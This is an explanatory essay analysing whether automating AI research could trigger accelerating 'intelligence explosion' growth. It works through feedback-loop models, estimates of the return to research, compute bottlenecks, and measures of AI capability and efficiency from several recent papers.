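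Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run enough AI to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of research tests, AI models used about half a million tokens on each job, which had an eight-hour limit. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

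But if the supply of chips is fixed, chips are a fixed input to software research, much as land is to the wider economy, because researchers use them to test ideas as well as to run AI workers. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power needed for training runs and experiments by the same proportion. The problem is much less serious if small experiments remain a good guide to what works in large models, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

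It is also unclear what would explode. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the model describes explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no more intelligent than before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues also apply their equation to smarter systems, but to do so they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

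Even if software improved without limit, output might not, because physical tasks could still limit production. Growth above 30 percent a year would last only if the AI systems designed better machines and people or robots built them. A software explosion and an economic explosion could therefore happen years apart.

Feedback loops that include hardware are slower than software loops but more likely to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop can do this by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements supported only by qualitative reasons, but the ranking makes sense because the replication argument applies to chip factories and not to research.

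Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, imagined the chip loop in 1985. In his model, as Ord describes it, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. Once they run on the faster chips, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of chip research and assumes that factories speed up along with the researchers. If each round of factory building takes two years and triples chipmaking capacity, capacity grows 73 percent a year. This growth rate is far above the 30 percent threshold, but growth is only exponential unless later rounds multiply capacity by more or take less time.

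Ord compares the loops by how long each cycle takes. Improving the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, improving the way developers train a new one takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the other parts don't improve.

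He thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, people set the pace and progress is roughly exponential. As AI takes over, each cycle of the feedback loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Eventually the cycles can't get any shorter, and progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. It then levels off as it approaches some limit on what AI systems can do. The equations for explosive growth would describe only the second phase. How much AI improves in that phase depends on how far developers can shorten the cycles, and the eigenvalue condition doesn't account for this.

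## How strong the loops are measured to be

Whether automated research leads to an explosion depends largely on the return to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which nobody can observe directly. Economists infer it from two growth rates. When people do all the research, technology in the standard equation grows at the rate S^λ/A^(1−φ), where A is the level of technology and S is research effort. This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of S must equal 1 − φ times the growth of A. Rearranging gives

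r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

If technology improves 1 percent a year while research effort grows 3 percent a year, r is 1/3. Ten times as many researchers would then eventually make technology about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If r were 1, technology would eventually be ten times as advanced.

The method assumes steady growth, so its estimate of r is too low when technological progress is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. The method also gives only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. Trammell and Korinek point out that economy-wide data can't show whether both are high or both are very low. If both are close to zero, extra researchers hardly speed up progress, whatever the ratio.

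### Estimates from a third to five

Technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, while the number of researchers has grown enormously. Bloom and his colleagues used this pattern to estimate a return of about 1/3 for the whole economy, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 comes from that estimate.

Ekerdt and Wu argue that counting researchers underestimates the return. As a larger share of the population went into research, the average ability of researchers fell, so effective research effort grew more slowly than the headcount. Trammell and Korinek report that correcting for this raises the estimate to about 3/5. The corrected figure seems more applicable to AI, because a company can run more copies of its best model instead of hiring less able researchers.

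The return for semiconductors is far higher. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, and the research workforce behind it has grown only one fifth as fast, which gives an r of about 5. This estimate assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. If advances in optics or chemistry contributed, the true return is lower.

For AI software, Eth and Davidson found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than that, so r is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with estimates for single fields:

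| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. For the other fields, the data are consistent with software progress either speeding up or fading once AI does the research.

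### What the whole-economy estimates imply

If machines do all the research, capital takes the place of S in the research equation, so β equals λ. The loop gain from the two-stock model is then

γ = σr/(1−α)

Measuring technology so that 1 percent more of it raises output by 1 percent makes σ equal to 1, and growth then explodes when α is above 1 − r. A return of 1/3 requires an α above 2/3, and a return of 3/5 requires an α above 2/5. Today's α of about a third is below both thresholds. Automating research alone would give a loop gain of 0.5 with the first estimate and 0.9 with the second. With Ekerdt and Wu's correction, even modest further automation of production would be enough to make growth explode.

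These thresholds depend on how technology enters the production function. Suppose it makes workers more effective instead of multiplying output as a whole:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Now σ equals 1 − α, which cancels the 1 − α in the denominator and leaves γ = r. Growth then explodes only if r is above 1, regardless of how much of the production machines do, as long as they don't do all of it.

In an intermediate case, economists might measure past technology by how effective it makes workers, while future technology multiplies all output. If α is one third, making workers 1 percent more effective raises output by only two thirds of a percent, so one has to multiply the estimated return by two thirds before using it in the first formula.

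| How technology works and how r was measured | α needed if r = 1/3 | α needed if r = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all output, measured the same way | above 0.67 | above 0.40 |
| Multiplies all output, but measured by its effect on workers | above 0.78 | above 0.60 |
| Makes only workers more effective, measured the same way | no α below 1 is enough | no α below 1 is enough |

Trammell and Korinek use the worker-only production function when AI automates research but production still depends on people, and the other kind when research and production are both automated. The figure of 2/3 therefore applies only if new technology makes machines more productive too.

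Automating research can matter even if the return r is below 1. If technology makes only workers more effective and the population grows, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from r to r/(1−r) times the population growth rate. If r is 1/3, the multiple rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and if r is 3/5, it rises from 0.6 to 1.5. There could also be a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers worldwide.

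### The feedback loop as three links

The whole-economy estimates describe research by people, so they say little about how much a better AI model speeds up work on the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure that directly. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their answer is a product of three elasticities, each the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent:

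| Link | Elasticity | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More research effort leads to better algorithms | about 1 | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| Better algorithms lead to more capable models | about 6.5 | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |
| More capable models add to research effort | unknown | Mostly surveys of AI companies' staff |

The product is the gain of this loop, so progress accelerates if it is above 1.

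The first link is the return to research. For algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year. For research effort, they average the growth of staff and of computing power for experiments, weighted by spending. These weights follow from a standard argument about costs. If a company spends its money well, its last dollar brings as much progress spent on staff as on computing power, so an input's share of spending equals the percentage effect of having 1 percent more of it. The weights hardly matter here, because both inputs have been growing about threefold a year.

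The second link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's attempt to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Across models, a 1 percent increase in training computing power goes with about 0.065 more points on the index. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so 0.065 points is a 6.5 percent rise in capability, and the elasticity is 6.5. They assume that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient has the same effect as adding 1 percent more computing power. On that assumption, algorithms must become about 15 percent more efficient to raise the index by one point.

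That leaves the third link, which is strong enough to meet the condition if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

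### Nine percent a point

The best available comparison covers the period since the appearance of coding agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision. When Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent a point, compounded.

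Multiplying the three links gives a loop gain of about 0.56, so the loop roughly doubles progress from other sources but can't sustain itself.

The 9 percent is more likely too high than too low as an average for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent a point. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, employs the paper's lead author.)

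The fourfold figure also describes only people's work, but research needs chips too. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training a model went to researchers' salaries. If labour has the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

The calculation also mixes data from two models. Staff reported the gain for Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8. If the right gap were 20 points, the figure would be 7 percent. A fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if the gap were under about nine points.

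But an average can hide a recent rise. If the entire gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Everyone involved expects the third link to have strengthened over time, because GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 matter far more for research than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did. So the calculation is fairly good evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest months.

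### How firm the 15 percent is

The threshold is less certain than the comparison with 9 percent makes it look, mainly because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Keeping their other figures gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Loop gain if each point adds 9 percent |
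|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself at 9 percent a point. The two lowest estimates and the threefold figure cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the others cover the whole process of building a model. The broader estimates arguably fit better, since the index reflects the finished model. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself therefore depends on which published estimate is used, and on accepting the fourfold gain, which is probably too high.

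Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this use out because it probably still accounted for little of total spending. Including it would lower the estimated return.

The second link may also fail when the supply of chips stops growing. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that most algorithmic progress has helped mainly in large training runs. The researchers account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If that pattern continues, better algorithms will add little capability until companies have more computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may have found large-scale improvements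 because companies were scaling up, and that with a fixed supply of chips they might look for improvements that work in small runs.

Another calculation makes the threshold look hard to reach. An older comparison of training and running costs implies that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. The point's effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, which no one outside the companies knows. To reach the 15 percent threshold, the share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and practically all of the spending if it is worth 15 percent more.

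All these figures leave out the economic loop, in which better models earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues set it aside because it is slower, but including it would lower the threshold.

### Signs that the loop is strengthening

Anthropic reports that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparisons of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing power for coding models suggests that its researchers find them worth the cost. These are companies' reports about their own products, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, but all three reports suggest that AI is becoming more useful in AI research.

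Evidence from controlled tasks is more mixed. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. METR also measured how much AI agents speed up the training of a small language model as spending on the agents increases. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup. If AI research generally works like this, running more copies of today's agents won't strengthen the loop much.

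The loop could also pass the threshold and then weaken again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, as in making existing code run faster. They also warn that models might improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work, in which case the economy would hardly change.

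### Does computing power limit research?

How much a fixed supply of chips would hold back software research depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no good estimate of this, but noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other.

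*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from companies' behaviour. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to staff, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have started using far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

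The first estimate treats all research computing power alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58. When computing power became 1 percent cheaper relative to staff, companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment becomes more expensive even though chips become cheaper. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

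The two results have different implications for whether software alone can explode. If the elasticity is above 1, it can when φ + λ is above 1, the usual condition. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, and software can explode only if φ is above 1. Each discovery would then have to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

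The second estimate suits the problem better, but its data are worse. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training computing power for every company and year, following a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of experiments as large as a full training run never changes. If companies ran fewer of them as they became more expensive, the data couldn't show it, which pushes the estimate towards zero. Another estimate is that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't change the results if it stayed constant over time, but the disagreement shows that people outside the companies know little about the ratio.

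Even a reliable estimate from past data might not hold during an explosion. In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill agreed that the elasticity may change over time. If it fell below 1 as AI researchers multiplied, software progress could accelerate for a while and then fade.

An experiment inside a company would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Because that is expensive, they also propose using AI agents instead of staff, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

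### Capability and efficiency

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the first two as separate conditions for a software explosion: capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much of that work a given number of chips can do. Both have to improve, because the tasks left to people hold research back if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

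Each condition has its own return to research, which must be above 1. For efficiency, the paper divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year, which gives a return of 1.07. Both growth rates are in logarithms, so 0.69 would be a doubling.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. It then estimates how much work consists of long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the return for capability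 is 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the first only barely. In 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. The paper stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. This result is more reliable and doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1.

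The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36. The lowest estimate includes only the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and would give 0.10. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning the other five inputs together.

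The result also depends on what counts as research effort. If it includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, it grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return drops to 0.80. The first link in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation has a similar value, 1, partly because they assume both faster progress and faster growth in effort, which offset each other. Their growth in effort combined with this paper's rate of progress would give 0.84, while their rate of progress combined with this paper's growth in effort would give 1.28.

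The capability return has a wider margin, but its figure for the share of work in long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. The model counts AI systems becoming better than any person at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency. It also omits the computing power needed for experiments, so if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, software progress could stall even where both conditions hold.
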